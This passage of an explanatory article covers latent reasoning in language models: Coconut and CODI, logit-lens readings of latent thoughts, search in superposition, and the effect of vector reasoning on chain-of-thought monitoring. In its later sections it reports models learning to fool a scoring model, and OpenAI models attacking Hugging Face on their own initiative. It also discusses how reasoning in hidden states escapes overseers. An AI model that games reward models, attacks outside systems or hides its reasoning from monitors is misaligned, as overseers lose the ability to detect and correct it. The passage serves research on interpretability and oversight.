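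A latent thought might still resemble a word's embedding, because it enters the network where the model has so far received only token embeddings. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, consider models that use the same vectors for embedding and unembedding. In such a model, choosing the top token and embedding it again amounts to moving the state to its nearest token vector. If the state is already close to one, feeding it back directly is almost the same operation. A model that has learned to use the embedding of "30" could then use a thought near that embedding with little further learning.

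The method depends on the written steps. When Hao and colleagues trained a model only on the final stage, it solved 14.4% of GSM8k problems, compared with 34.1% after the full sequence of stages. A model that answered without reasoning solved 16.5%.

### How CODI distils a written chain

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains one model on written and latent reasoning at the same time. For each question, the model learns to write out the solution and answer as the teacher, and produces six latent thoughts and then the answer as the student. A small two-layer network transforms each latent thought before the model receives it as input.

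The two tasks meet at one token, the colon in "The answer is:". The loss has three parts, with weights α, β and γ:

L = α L(teacher) + β L(student) + γ L(match)

L(match) = average over layers ℓ of |h(teacher, ℓ) − h(student, ℓ)|

The first two losses are ordinary cross-entropy. The third measures the entry-by-entry difference between the student's and teacher's hidden states at the colon, and adjusts only the student's. At the colon, the teacher's state has drawn on the written steps through attention, while the student's can draw only on the question and the latent thoughts. The latent thoughts therefore have to provide the information that the teacher gets from the written steps.

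Shen and colleagues leave the final step out of the teacher's solution. Otherwise the teacher could copy that step's result to the colon, and the student would learn to imitate a state that reflects little reasoning. With GPT-2, keeping the final step lowered accuracy from 43.7% to 31.7%, and removing the matching term instead lowered it to 24.5%.

CODI's thoughts get even less guidance towards words than Coconut's, because no written step follows them. Yet Shen and colleagues projected the thoughts onto the vocabulary and found the expected intermediate results among the top five tokens for most problems the model answered correctly. The match rate was 97.1% for problems with one intermediate result, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three. The thoughts in between often decoded into nothing meaningful.

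When trained to write out only the kind of content decoded from the latent thoughts, GPT-2 reached 34.0% with a chain of bare results and 35.7% with operators added, well short of CODI's 43.7%. The decoded numbers probably don't capture everything the latent thoughts contribute, although the models also differed in how they were trained.

### Reading the crossword problem

These first readings covered either a few examples or only the intermediate results, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, looked for whole solutions. They tested both methods on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (about a billion), and read the ten top-scoring tokens for each of a model's six latent thoughts. They read only the arithmetic models, because on two sets of logic puzzles the models gave nearly the same answers without any latent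 thoughts.

Coconut on GPT-2 Small produced the vectors below for the crossword problem. The model outputs the seventh vector after taking the sixth thought as input, and does not feed the seventh back in.

| Vector | Tokens of interest among the top three | Place in the written solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 10 | Operands of the first step |
| 2 | 30 (top) | Result of the first step |
| 3 | "whereas" | None |
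| 4 | 5, 8 | Operands of the second step |
| 5 | 40 (top) | Result of the second step |
| 6 | 30 | Operand of the third step |
| 7 | 70 (top) | Answer |

All the operands and results of the solution appear in the right order, in separate vectors. The multiplication and addition signs are missing. Operators rarely appear among the models' top tokens, so a reader has to infer them from the numbers. The top token is also misleading at vectors 1, 4 and 6, where it is the marker that normally introduces the answer.

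### Searching for a known solution

To check this on 1,194 test problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a search that works backwards from the answer.

1. Check that the correct answer is among the top ten tokens at the position where the model gives its answer. This is automatic when the model is right.
2. Look for the operands of the last step among the top ten tokens at earlier positions.
3. If an operand is itself the result of an earlier step, look for that step's operands further back, and continue until every step has been traced or one is missing.

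The search ignores operators and counts a solution as found only if every operand comes before its result. For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, it found the reference solution in 54% of the correctly answered problems. Many problems have several valid solutions, and accepting any solution from a known set raised the figure to 65%. Letting the search take operands from the question as well as the thoughts raised it to 93%.

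The last rule makes the test considerably easier. In the crossword problem, 10, 3, 5 and 8 are in the question and 70 is the answer, so only 30 and 40 must appear in the thoughts. In a typical two-step problem, only one number must. The 93% is therefore best read as the share of correct answers whose intermediate results are visible in order.

The other three models show little more than that. The search found a solution for 65% to 71% of their correct answers when it could use operands from the question, but for only 8% to 17% when it could not. The thoughts of CODI and the larger Coconut model generally contain results but not operands.

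A search over ten tokens at each of seven positions has many chances to find a match by luck. As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to five other problems with the same number of steps. The search found at least one of the five only 2% to 8% of the time, even when operands from the question were allowed. But this control may be too easy. In the published pseudocode, the search stops if a solution's final answer is not among the top ten tokens at the answer position. If the solutions to the other problems went through the same check, most would have failed it before the search reached a latent thought. A harder control would use wrong steps that lead to the right answer.

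The same check affects the comparison with wrong answers. When the models answered incorrectly, the search still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. But about half of these problems failed at step 1, because the correct answer was in the top ten at the answer position for only 47% to 56% of them. The gap between right and wrong answers is real, but part of it comes from whether the correct answer was in that top ten, not from what was in the model's thoughts.

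Coconut's latent thoughts sometimes show where a wrong answer came from. In one problem, Bailey starts with an unknown sum, receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. The solution is 5 × 8 = 40 and then 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut's thoughts show the 40, but then show 140 more strongly than 60, and the model answers 140. It seems to have added 40 to 100 instead of subtracting it.

Longer solutions are harder to find. With operands from the question allowed, the success rate on GPT-2 Small falls from 99% for two steps to 38% for five with Coconut, and from 85% to 20% with CODI. Some of these failures come from the search. In one problem, the reference solution adds three people's crabs in two steps, but the model appears to add them in one. In another, the reference solution has 30/100 for 30%, but the thought shows only "30". Like long words, numbers that the tokenizer splits appear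 at best as fragments. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that their figures are a lower bound on how interpretable the models are. This is a reasonable claim about which solutions are present, but it doesn't show whether the models use them.

### Reading a solution that nobody knows in advance

An overseer usually has no reference solution to look for in the latent thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's other method, forward chaining, builds a solution from the thoughts alone and tests it by changing the question.

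It treats the top-scoring whole number in each vector as the result of some step. It then lists every combination of operands and operators that could produce this number, taking operands from the question, earlier results and the top numbers at a preceding position. To test each candidate step, it changes one number in the question, runs the model again and checks whether the result in the thought changes as the step predicts.

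In one example problem, Ali has won 22 medals, Izzy has won 5 fewer, and the number of medals given out is ten times their total. One vector of CODI on Llama decodes to 17, which could come from 22 − 5 or, less sensibly, from 5 + 22 − 10.

| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | The thought shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes another number | 18 (for 23), 16 (for 21) | 18 (for 23) | 18, 16 |
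| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The subtraction passes all three tests, and the odd alternative passes one. The method handles 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390 the same way, then joins the steps that lead to the answer.

For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, forward chaining found and verified a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three tests, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. In the medal problem, a step that the model was evidently not taking also passed one test, which is a reason to prefer the stricter figures. But the strictest rule also rejects some genuine steps, because a model can fail a test by miscalculating the altered problem.

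On wrong answers, the rate for the same model was up to 62 percentage points lower. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps in these cases, which makes it more likely to miscalculate. If that holds up, a missing solution would be a useful warning sign even for someone who doesn't know the right answer.

Moving to the larger base model, Llama, changed CODI's rates by at most 8 points but lowered Coconut's share of verified solutions by up to 49 points. The backward search had still found intermediate results in most of the correct answers from Coconut on Llama, but it accepted anything in the top ten, whereas forward chaining uses only the top number.

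The method also needs problems in which every number is a single token and differs from the others, the possible operators are few and known, and each step depends on something in the question that a researcher can change. Only 460 of the 1,319 test problems qualified. Logic puzzles are a poor fit because many of their steps would have the same result, "true" or "false".

### Does the model use the numbers it shows?

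Changing the question shows that a number in a thought changes with the input as a calculated value would, but not that the model uses the number. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their evidence as correlational. Editing the thoughts directly is a better test of this use.

The crudest alteration replaces each thought with the average for its position over many problems, which removes any information specific to the question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that this lowered accuracy on GPT-2 Small by 26.0 points for Coconut and 31.5 for CODI. On Llama, CODI lost 25.0 points but Coconut only 5.8. Coconut on Llama, which had the fewest verified solutions, therefore also depends least on its thoughts. Its unreadable thoughts may not encode another way of reasoning, because the model seems to do much of its computation outside them.

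Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe more specific evidence for CODI on Llama, from an earlier experiment on three-step problems in which the third and fifth vectors held the two intermediate results. The experiment used activation patching, which replaces a vector with one recorded on other problems. Accuracy did not change when the replacement was an average over problems with the same intermediate result, but it fell when the replacement came from problems with a different result. In that case the model sometimes gave exactly the answer that the new number implied, far more often than after a random replacement. The model therefore uses the numbers decoded from these two vectors. However, the problems all followed fixed templates with small numbers, and the model could still work out part of the answer from the question.

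In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) question a different inference, that decoded numbers reveal something special about latent reasoning. They trained a control model in the same stages as Coconut but replaced the thoughts with fixed, learned tokens, so the model never fed a state from one position into the input of the next. When they projected its final states at those positions onto the vocabulary, the correct intermediate results appeared more often overall than in CODI. A GPT-2 that had learned only from written solutions also alternated between readable and unreadable positions in a similar way.

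This makes sense in the crossword problem, where the network can attend to "10" and "3" in the question and compute 30 within its layers at any spare position, whether or not it then feeds the vector back. A readable 30 therefore shows that the model calculated it, but not that the model passed it on as a latent thought. In all the models, the match between a thought's position and that of its expected step also declined sharply along the chain.

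When Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts altogether, accuracy on arithmetic changed as follows:

| Model (GPT-2 Small) | With thoughts | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed tokens in place of thoughts | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut with stages mixed during training | 30.8% | 39.1% |

The control model shows many correct numbers but loses only five points when the positions that show them are removed, so the number of readable results is a poor guide to how much a model depends on its thoughts. Removing thoughts can also mislead as a test. The model in the last row had practised other stages throughout training, so it may have written out more of the solution when it had no latent thoughts.

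Removal can also mislead in the other direction, because a model may have a backup route that it uses only when the thoughts are missing. Aswal and colleagues therefore ran each model on a question, ran it again on a question with a different answer, and inserted states from the first run into the second. They measured recovery as

recovery = 1 − KL(first run, patched run) / KL(first run, second run)

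which is 1 if the output returns completely to that of the first run and 0 if it does not move towards it. On arithmetic, inserting all the thought positions together gave the strongest recovery for Coconut and CODI, stronger than inserting the states of the question. A single thought recovered little. The influence is there, but it is spread over several thoughts.

Influence is more concentrated within each thought. The researchers found the directions in which a small change would most affect the loss. Removing these directions lowered arithmetic accuracy in every model, while removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. The researchers did not determine what the influential directions mean, and it is still unknown whether these match the directions of readable tokens.

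All these models are tiny by current standards. Chang and colleagues applied both methods to models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The top token matched the written step in 38% of cases, and a learned linear map could turn latent thoughts into close approximations of the model's hidden states at the end of written steps. They interpret the results as showing that latent thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of written steps.

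Their interventions give less support to that reading:

| Intervention | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent thoughts | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
| Turn an early thought towards a vector that supports the answer | 21.5% |
| Nudge an early thought in the direction that makes the answer more likely | 24.1% |
| Insert the latent thoughts from another problem | 2.5% |
| Insert the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

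Chang and colleagues emphasise the two deliberate edits, which show that early thoughts can steer the answer. But they chose those edits for their effect on the answer, so the edits don't show what a thought's usual content does. The last two rows are better evidence on that question. Substituting a written chain from another problem nearly always changed the answer, while substituting a latent chain almost never did. If latent thoughts worked like a compressed written solution, one would expect the two figures to be much closer.

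Chang and colleagues also used their findings to adjust the model's thoughts while it was running, which raised accuracy slightly, by 0.4 to 1.8 points across their tests.

### Longer chains lose their middle steps

Word problems are an awkward test because a model can often reach the answer in several ways. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a task with only one sequence of intermediate values. The model receives numbers x(1), x(2) and so on, and computes

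s(1) = x(1), s(t) = s(t−1) × x(t) + 1, keeping the remainder after division by 50

With inputs 7, 3 and 4, the intermediate value s(2) is 22, and the answer s(3) is 89 − 50 = 39. A small three-layer CODI model was trained on this task.

With three inputs, the logit lens showed s(2) at all six latent thoughts, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. To see where the model used it, Liang and Pan changed the second input and then restored states from the original run one at a time. Accuracy returned to 100% when they restored the state at the marker just before the thoughts. Restoring the first thought brought back about 80% and the second about 70%, but restoring later thoughts brought back nothing.

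In another test, the answer position could attend to only one of the thoughts or markers, and any one of the first four thoughts was enough to restore most of the accuracy. So the third and fourth thoughts can supply the value, even though restoring just one of them can't outweigh the altered states around it. Neither test showed any sign that the model uses the fifth and sixth thoughts, although s(2) is still readable there. A reader couldn't tell these two thoughts from the others by looking only at the projections.

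The model copies the last input directly to the answer position, bypassing the latent thoughts. It does the final calculation there, so even a perfect reading of the thoughts would miss that step.

Both intermediate values still appeared with four inputs, but only the last one or two appeared with five or more. Linear probes did no better than the lens at finding the earlier ones. Either the model computes them in a form that neither method can read, or it solves the problem without them.

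Liang and Pan argue that the arithmetic sometimes lets the model do without intermediate values. For example, multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 turns both 7 and 12 into 20, so the model could have ignored the difference between them from the start. If the divisor is a prime number such as 53, multiplying by anything other than a multiple of 53 keeps all values distinct, so every earlier input still matters. With prime divisors, accuracy dropped and the readable intermediate values mostly disappeared. The six latent thoughts therefore seem to hold a step-by-step record only when the chain is short, and a partial one when the model can discard some of the history.

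### Would thoughts stay readable without written solutions?

Every model with readable thoughts in these experiments had learned from written solutions. For arithmetic, the training solutions were also unusually easy to recognise in a list of top tokens, because the researchers had reduced them to bare equations. The readability might come from this training rather than from latent reasoning itself.

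Two results suggest that latent thoughts decode into words because the model also learns to write solutions. Aswal and colleagues found almost no correct intermediate results in the original GPT-2, but found them after training on written solutions, even without latent training. Shen and colleagues tried a version of CODI with a separate, finished model as the teacher, so the student never learned to write solutions. The student's thoughts did not decode into anything meaningful. When they added the writing task to its training, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 42.2%. The poor decoding might only reflect how badly the first student reasoned, though its accuracy was still higher than the 19.1% of a model with no reasoning.

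Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, learned to reason in vectors during its general training, not by replacing the steps of written solutions. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) describes it as having two opening blocks, four blocks that it runs repeatedly, and two closing blocks, so with r repetitions a state passes through 2 + 4r + 2 blocks before the model predicts a token. The loop runs at a single position, so there is no row of latent thoughts to read. The study decoded the intermediate states directly, with the logit lens, and also through the closing blocks. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that it found evidence against a structured chain of steps, and that the projections became less meaningful as depth increased. Huginn differs from Coconut and CODI in too many ways for this to settle the question.

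A direct test would need a model that learned latent reasoning from questions and answers alone and became good at it. Coconut without its stages is trained this way, but it does no better than a model that doesn't reason. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that projection may fail on models with weaker ties to natural language. The link between latent thoughts and words can weaken even when training includes written solutions. According to Aswal and colleagues, the SIM-CoT paper, which proposes adding a decoding loss, found that when latent reasoning is scaled up, the thoughts can grow more alike and drift away from the vectors of the vocabulary.

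## What does a model gain by reasoning outside words?

Even when latent thoughts can be decoded into words, a list of top tokens is a poorer record than written text. A developer who wants readable reasoning could require the model to write it down. How much the model would lose under that rule depends on what it can do with vectors that it can't do with words.

### How much can one step carry?

Choosing one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens conveys at most log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits. The 768 numbers in a hidden state of GPT-2 Small, at 16 bits each, can store up to 768 × 16 = 12,288 bits, or about 787 tokens' worth. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) argues that writing also restricts a model to concepts that language can express.

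Both figures are upper limits. A token conveys 15.6 bits only if every token is equally likely, and at a perplexity of 4 it conveys 2 bits on average. The vector probably falls much further short of its limit. To use all 12,288 bits, the later layers would have to respond differently to two states that differ only in the last binary digit of one number, but rounding, normalisation and sums over hundreds of entries blur such differences. Training would also have to teach the model to write that much into the vector and read it back.

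Besides having limited precision, a latent thought can't add information about the problem. It is a fixed function of the question and the earlier thoughts, all of which the model can still consult, so it can only save the model from working something out again. The gain depends on how much of a half-finished calculation the model has to pass from its top layer back to its bottom layer. After 10 × 3 = 30, that may be a single number.

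In practice, more capacity does not reliably make a model more accurate. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 Small to write out its arithmetic, and it used 31 tokens per problem on average, including the answer. Those tokens can hold at most 484 bits, while Coconut's six latent thoughts have room for 73,728. The model trained to write out its arithmetic solved 41.6% of the problems, and Coconut solved 33.1%.

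### Several search paths in one vector

The main theoretical argument for latent reasoning concerns search. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) study a model that receives a starting node, two candidate destinations and a list of one-way links between nodes. The model has to pick the only candidate that can be reached from the starting node.

Suppose the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→G, the start is A, and the candidates are E and G. A written chain has to name either B or C next. If it names B, it arrives at D, a dead end, and has to go back. The model in the proof keeps every node it has reached in one vector instead. If V(c) is the set of nodes within c links of the start, and u(v) is the token vector of node v, then thought number c is

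t(c) = (1/√|V(c)|) × sum of u(v) over all v in V(c)

Zhu and colleagues call such a combination a *superposition*. Dividing by the square root of the number of nodes keeps the vector's length at 1. In the example, writing each node's vector as its letter:

t(0) = A

t(1) = (A + B + C)/√3

t(2) = (A + B + C + D + E)/√5

They prove that a transformer with only two layers can compute each thought from the one before.

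1. In the first layer, attention copies the source and target of each link into the vector at the marker that follows that link in the prompt.
2. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link whose source it already contains, and adds the targets of those links to itself.
3. The feed-forward part removes any node whose weight is below a threshold and gives the remaining nodes equal weight.
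4. After the last thought, an answer marker compares the weights of the two candidates. In t(2), E has a weight of 1/√5, or about 0.45, and G has 0, so the model answers E.

The number of thoughts grows with the graph's diameter, which is the number of links on the shortest route between the two connected nodes that are farthest apart. The best known construction for written reasoning in a transformer with a fixed number of layers takes on the order of n² steps, where n is the number of nodes. Zhu and colleagues didn't prove that written reasoning needs that many steps, and they leave the question to future work.

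The proof also assumes a very wide hidden state. Every node has its own token, all token vectors are perpendicular to each other, and the hidden state has three blocks that are each at least as wide as the vocabulary. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the hidden state would need more than 150,000 numbers, compared with 768 in GPT-2 Small. Zhu and colleagues point out that nearly perpendicular vectors would fit into a smaller space, but the theorem covers only exactly perpendicular ones. The researchers also set the weights by hand, so the theorem doesn't establish that training would find them.

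A superposition of this kind is still readable as words. Projecting t(2) onto the vocabulary puts the five nodes in a tie for first place, and a list of the top ten tokens would show the whole search until it had reached more than ten nodes. The model benefits from not having to choose one word, and it can do this while its reasoning remains a combination of vocabulary tokens.

To see whether training produces such a solution, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer Coconut model from scratch on part of ProsQA, a set of puzzles about invented categories ("Every yerpus is a yimpus") that ask which of two categories someone belongs to. The model was almost always right. Guessing gives 50%, and two-layer models that wrote out their reasoning or answered immediately scored about 75%. A twelve-layer model that wrote out its reasoning scored 83%.

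The latent thoughts were more similar to the vectors of reachable nodes than to those of unreachable ones, even though the training solutions contained only the correct path. But the search was very uneven. At the first step, links from reachable nodes had an average attention score of 2.12, against 0.04 for the others. By the fourth step, links from reachable nodes averaged 0.29 and the others 0.12, while links on the correct path averaged 2.23. A second model, trained to predict random nodes at the right distance instead of nodes on the correct path, was about as accurate and searched in a similar way.

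### Do pretrained models search this way?

The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) lists exploring several paths at once among the new abilities that latent reasoning brings. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) looked for this ability in models that had first learned ordinary language, and mostly didn't find it.

They began with Soft Thinking, which needs no extra training. It feeds the model an average of all token embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. For the state (2, 1) in the four-token toy model, this gives about (0.90, 0.75) instead of the (1, 1) that a written step would give.

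In practice, one token usually has almost all the weight in the mixture. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the mixture weights had an average entropy of about 0.26 bits, the same as an even choice among 1.2 tokens. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replaced a mixture with its top token, the hidden states kept almost the same direction (an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means identical). Where the weight was more spread out, it was mostly split between prepositions or punctuation marks, such as "(" and "{", rather than between different lines of reasoning.

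Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Pythia-1B equal blends of randomly chosen tokens to see what happens to a genuine mixture. The entropy of the model's logit lens readout fell sharply in the last layers. The entropy stayed high in a copy with random weights, and the drop developed gradually during pretraining. They conclude that learning to predict the next token teaches a model to commit to one token. But the logit lens could miss alternatives that the middle layers store in other directions.

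The results were clearer when the researchers trained Coconut models on ProsQA from pretrained networks, using GPT-2 and three other models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Removing all the latent thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. When the researchers projected GPT-2's latent thoughts onto the vocabulary, the final answer dominated from the first thought onwards. In a model with written reasoning, the correct next step ranked highest at first, and the answer overtook it only at the end. Coconut seems to have computed the answer while processing the question and then kept it through the latent thoughts.

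Models trained from scratch did use their thoughts. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with them and 13.8% without. Its thoughts gave more weight to the correct next node but still gave considerable weight to that node's neighbours. Random guessing would score about 50%, so removing the thoughts must also have disrupted the model in some other way. Models that learned from written solutions before switching to latent thoughts showed a similar pattern, so practice at predicting tokens can't be the only reason superposition disappears in pretrained models.

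Width mattered more than depth. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with two layers and 768 numbers per state reached 96.0%, while one with twelve layers and 320 numbers per state reached 72.4%. With 64 numbers per state, no model got above 68.3% at any depth. This fits the theorem, whose construction would need at least 120 numbers per state for the 40 tokens in these puzzles. So small models can learn to search in superposition if they are trained for it from the start and have wide enough states, but there is little sign of it in models adapted from existing ones.

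### Written and latent reasoning on the same problems

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained a separate model for each of four ways of answering and compared their accuracy. The arithmetic problems come from GSM8k-Aug, a version of GSM8k with about 386,000 training problems.

| Reasoning | GPT-2 Small, arithmetic | GPT-2 Small, ProsQA | Llama-3.2-1B, arithmetic | Llama-3.2-1B, ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
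| None | 16.8% | 76.0% | 30.1% | 87.8% |
| Written | 41.6% | 74.2% | 59.4% | 95.2% |
| Coconut | 33.1% | 98.0% | 35.7% | 97.6% |
| CODI | 42.2% | 81.6% | 56.0% | 99.0% |

On arithmetic, CODI roughly matches written reasoning with the smaller model and falls slightly behind with the larger one. It uses less than half as many tokens and latent thoughts (12 against 31, and 13 against 30), so its clearest advantage is speed. Coconut is well behind on both models. Its result on Llama may be too low, since Shen and colleagues had reported 45.3% for the same method and model, probably with different training settings.

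On ProsQA, both latent methods beat written reasoning, as the theory of parallel search would predict. But ProsQA is one of the two sets of logic puzzles on which the models barely need their latent thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped the reasoning early and recorded how much of it a model needed before it first gave the same answer as it did after full reasoning. On ProsQA, the GPT-2 models needed 92% of their steps when reasoning in writing, 2.5% of their latent thoughts when trained with CODI, and none when trained with Coconut. On arithmetic, the figures were 98%, 44% and 54%.

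Differences in training might explain the lead on ProsQA if the thoughts don't. Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, which the model without reasoning isn't trained on. On GPT-2, Coconut also made 50 passes over the data, compared with 25 for the model that reasons in writing and the one that answers directly. To separate the effect of training from that of reasoning, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer in all three modes (reasoning outside words, reasoning in writing and answering directly) by minimizing the sum of the three losses. Marker tokens after the question select the mode.

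| Model | Arithmetic: none / written / latent | ProsQA: none / written / latent |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 Small | 22.4 / 41.3 / 22.1% | 94.2 / 88.2 / 94.2% |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 29.2 / 59.4 / 30.1% | 99.8 / 98.4 / 99.8% |
| CODI, GPT-2 Small | 27.8 / 37.2 / 33.7% | 79.8 / 72.6 / 80.0% |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 36.1 / 53.6 / 33.7% | 96.8 / 94.8 / 96.4% |

Latent reasoning and no reasoning perform practically equally on ProsQA when the models get the same training. In the first table, Coconut on GPT-2 scored 22 points higher than the model without reasoning. A model that gets the full training but answers immediately closes 18 points of that gap, so most of the apparent gain from latent reasoning on these puzzles came from the training. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the written solutions from that of the extra passes.

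The arithmetic columns are weaker evidence against latent reasoning because learning three modes at once seems to have damaged the latent mode in particular. CODI's latent score on Llama fell from 56.0% to 33.7%, while its written score was only about six points lower than the separately trained model's. In an earlier run of the same comparison, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite, CODI on Llama scored 36.7% without reasoning, 42.1% with written reasoning and 41.6% with latent reasoning. This suggests that latent reasoning helps with arithmetic about as much as written reasoning does.

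### Larger models

Other methods, some tested on larger models, have given more favourable evidence. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues cite a 2026 method that trains continuous thoughts by reinforcement learning and performs about as well as written reasoning on well-known mathematics benchmarks. The Soft Thinking paper also reported slight gains in mathematics. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues didn't test thoughts trained by reinforcement learning, so their negative findings may not apply to them.

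Another approach is to run the same layers repeatedly, as Huginn does. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes research in which these looped models do internally the reasoning that other models do in a chain of thought, and in which reasoning depends more on the depth of computation than on the number of parameters. It also cites a result that latent thoughts are more efficient for computation that can run in parallel, but written steps are better when a problem requires random sampling to approximate a solution. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) develops the looped approach further.

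In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had improved its Astra model's performance with a technique that also makes less of the model's thinking visible. The technique is *recurrent depth*, another name for looped layers. Kahn (2026) explains in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that it can considerably reduce the computing power needed for each prompt. This is the best sign so far that reasoning outside words helps at the largest scale, though it supports only looping within a position, not latent thoughts like Coconut's.

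### Should developers keep the reasoning in text?

The case for text rests on oversight. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that AI systems that reason in human language give overseers a rare opportunity to look for an intention to misbehave. They acknowledge that some misbehaviour will still escape notice. Because the opportunity may not last, they ask leading developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. The authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* ("Neuralese" is a popular name for reasoning in vectors.)

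In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to reconstruct what had happened.

There is also an argument that latent reasoning could make models safer because of how developers can train it. A written chain involves choosing tokens at random, and gradients can't pass through those choices, so developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, which scores the results. When results can't be checked exactly, as with jokes, a second model typically provides the score, and the first can learn to fool it. A latent chain involves no random choices, so ordinary training on a set of good answers can adjust every thought to make those answers more likely, without a scoring model that could be fooled.

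The first objection is that written reasoning can pursue the same goal. Let r be a sampled chain, x the question and y a known good answer, and reward each chain by R(r) = ln p(y | x, r). Then

gradient of average R = average of [R(r) × gradient of ln p(r | x) + gradient of R(r)]

The first term makes chains with a high reward more likely, and the second makes the answer more likely after a given chain. This method doesn't need a scoring model either. The remaining difference is that it is less efficient, because it learns only from the chains it samples. But when latent chains are trained, gradients can shrink or explode as they pass back through many steps.

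Easier training also doesn't make a model better aligned. Gradients can make its outputs look right on the training examples without determining what process produces them or how the model will behave on other inputs. A written chain of thought at least exposes part of that process. The proposal also suits only a narrow range of tasks. An agent that uses tools will probably still need reinforcement learning, and a request for a story has so many good answers that a model can't usefully reason its way towards the one in the training set. Easier training is a real advantage, but it doesn't obviously make up for the loss of a readable record.

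The report about Astra turned this into a public dispute. According to Hashim, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that if the report was true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, which could lead other companies to go further until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

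Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He and his colleagues said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. He added that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Hashim explains that this matters because a model that can do at most twice as much in one step still has to write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. He had also co-written the 2025 paper. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the paper included a request for developers to report changes of this kind.

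Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons that don't depend on the architecture, and OpenAI's own research supports him. In March 2026, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that leading models had little control over what they write while reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide things there. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control, and that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without writing anything. These measures are imperfect proxies, but the researchers conclude from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

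*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This stage made the reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose chains of thought had become less revealing.

The finding about perplexity is harder to act on, because pretraining is meant to lower perplexity. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link, asks every leading developer to publish its own figures, and notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond monitoring chains of thought. A rule against latent thoughts and looped layers would not affect this trend, because a model whose written reasoning is all in English can still do more and more of its reasoning in its hidden states, where an overseer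 needs a lens or a probe to follow it.

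## What happens when every layer is trained to predict the next word?

A developer who wants readable middle layers can add a next-word loss to them, a technique known as *deep supervision*. Most researchers who use it want faster training or faster output. Their experiments therefore measure how well the middle layers predict the next word, which is not quite the same as how well a person could follow the reasoning there.

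### One loss at every depth

The idea comes from image classification. *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) describes an earlier design, deeply-supervised nets, which puts a classifier on every hidden layer and minimises the sum of the final loss and all the intermediate ones. For a language model, the combined loss is

L = sum over layers ℓ of λ(ℓ) × average of −ln p(ℓ)(next token)

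p(ℓ) = softmax(U(ℓ) · norm(h(ℓ)))

The weight λ(ℓ) sets how much the loss at layer ℓ counts, and in ordinary training only the last layer's weight is above zero. Each layer can have its own output matrix U(ℓ), or all layers can share the model's unembedding U. With the shared matrix, the loss at layer ℓ is the cross-entropy of the logit lens at that layer, so training directly improves the logit lens's next-word predictions.

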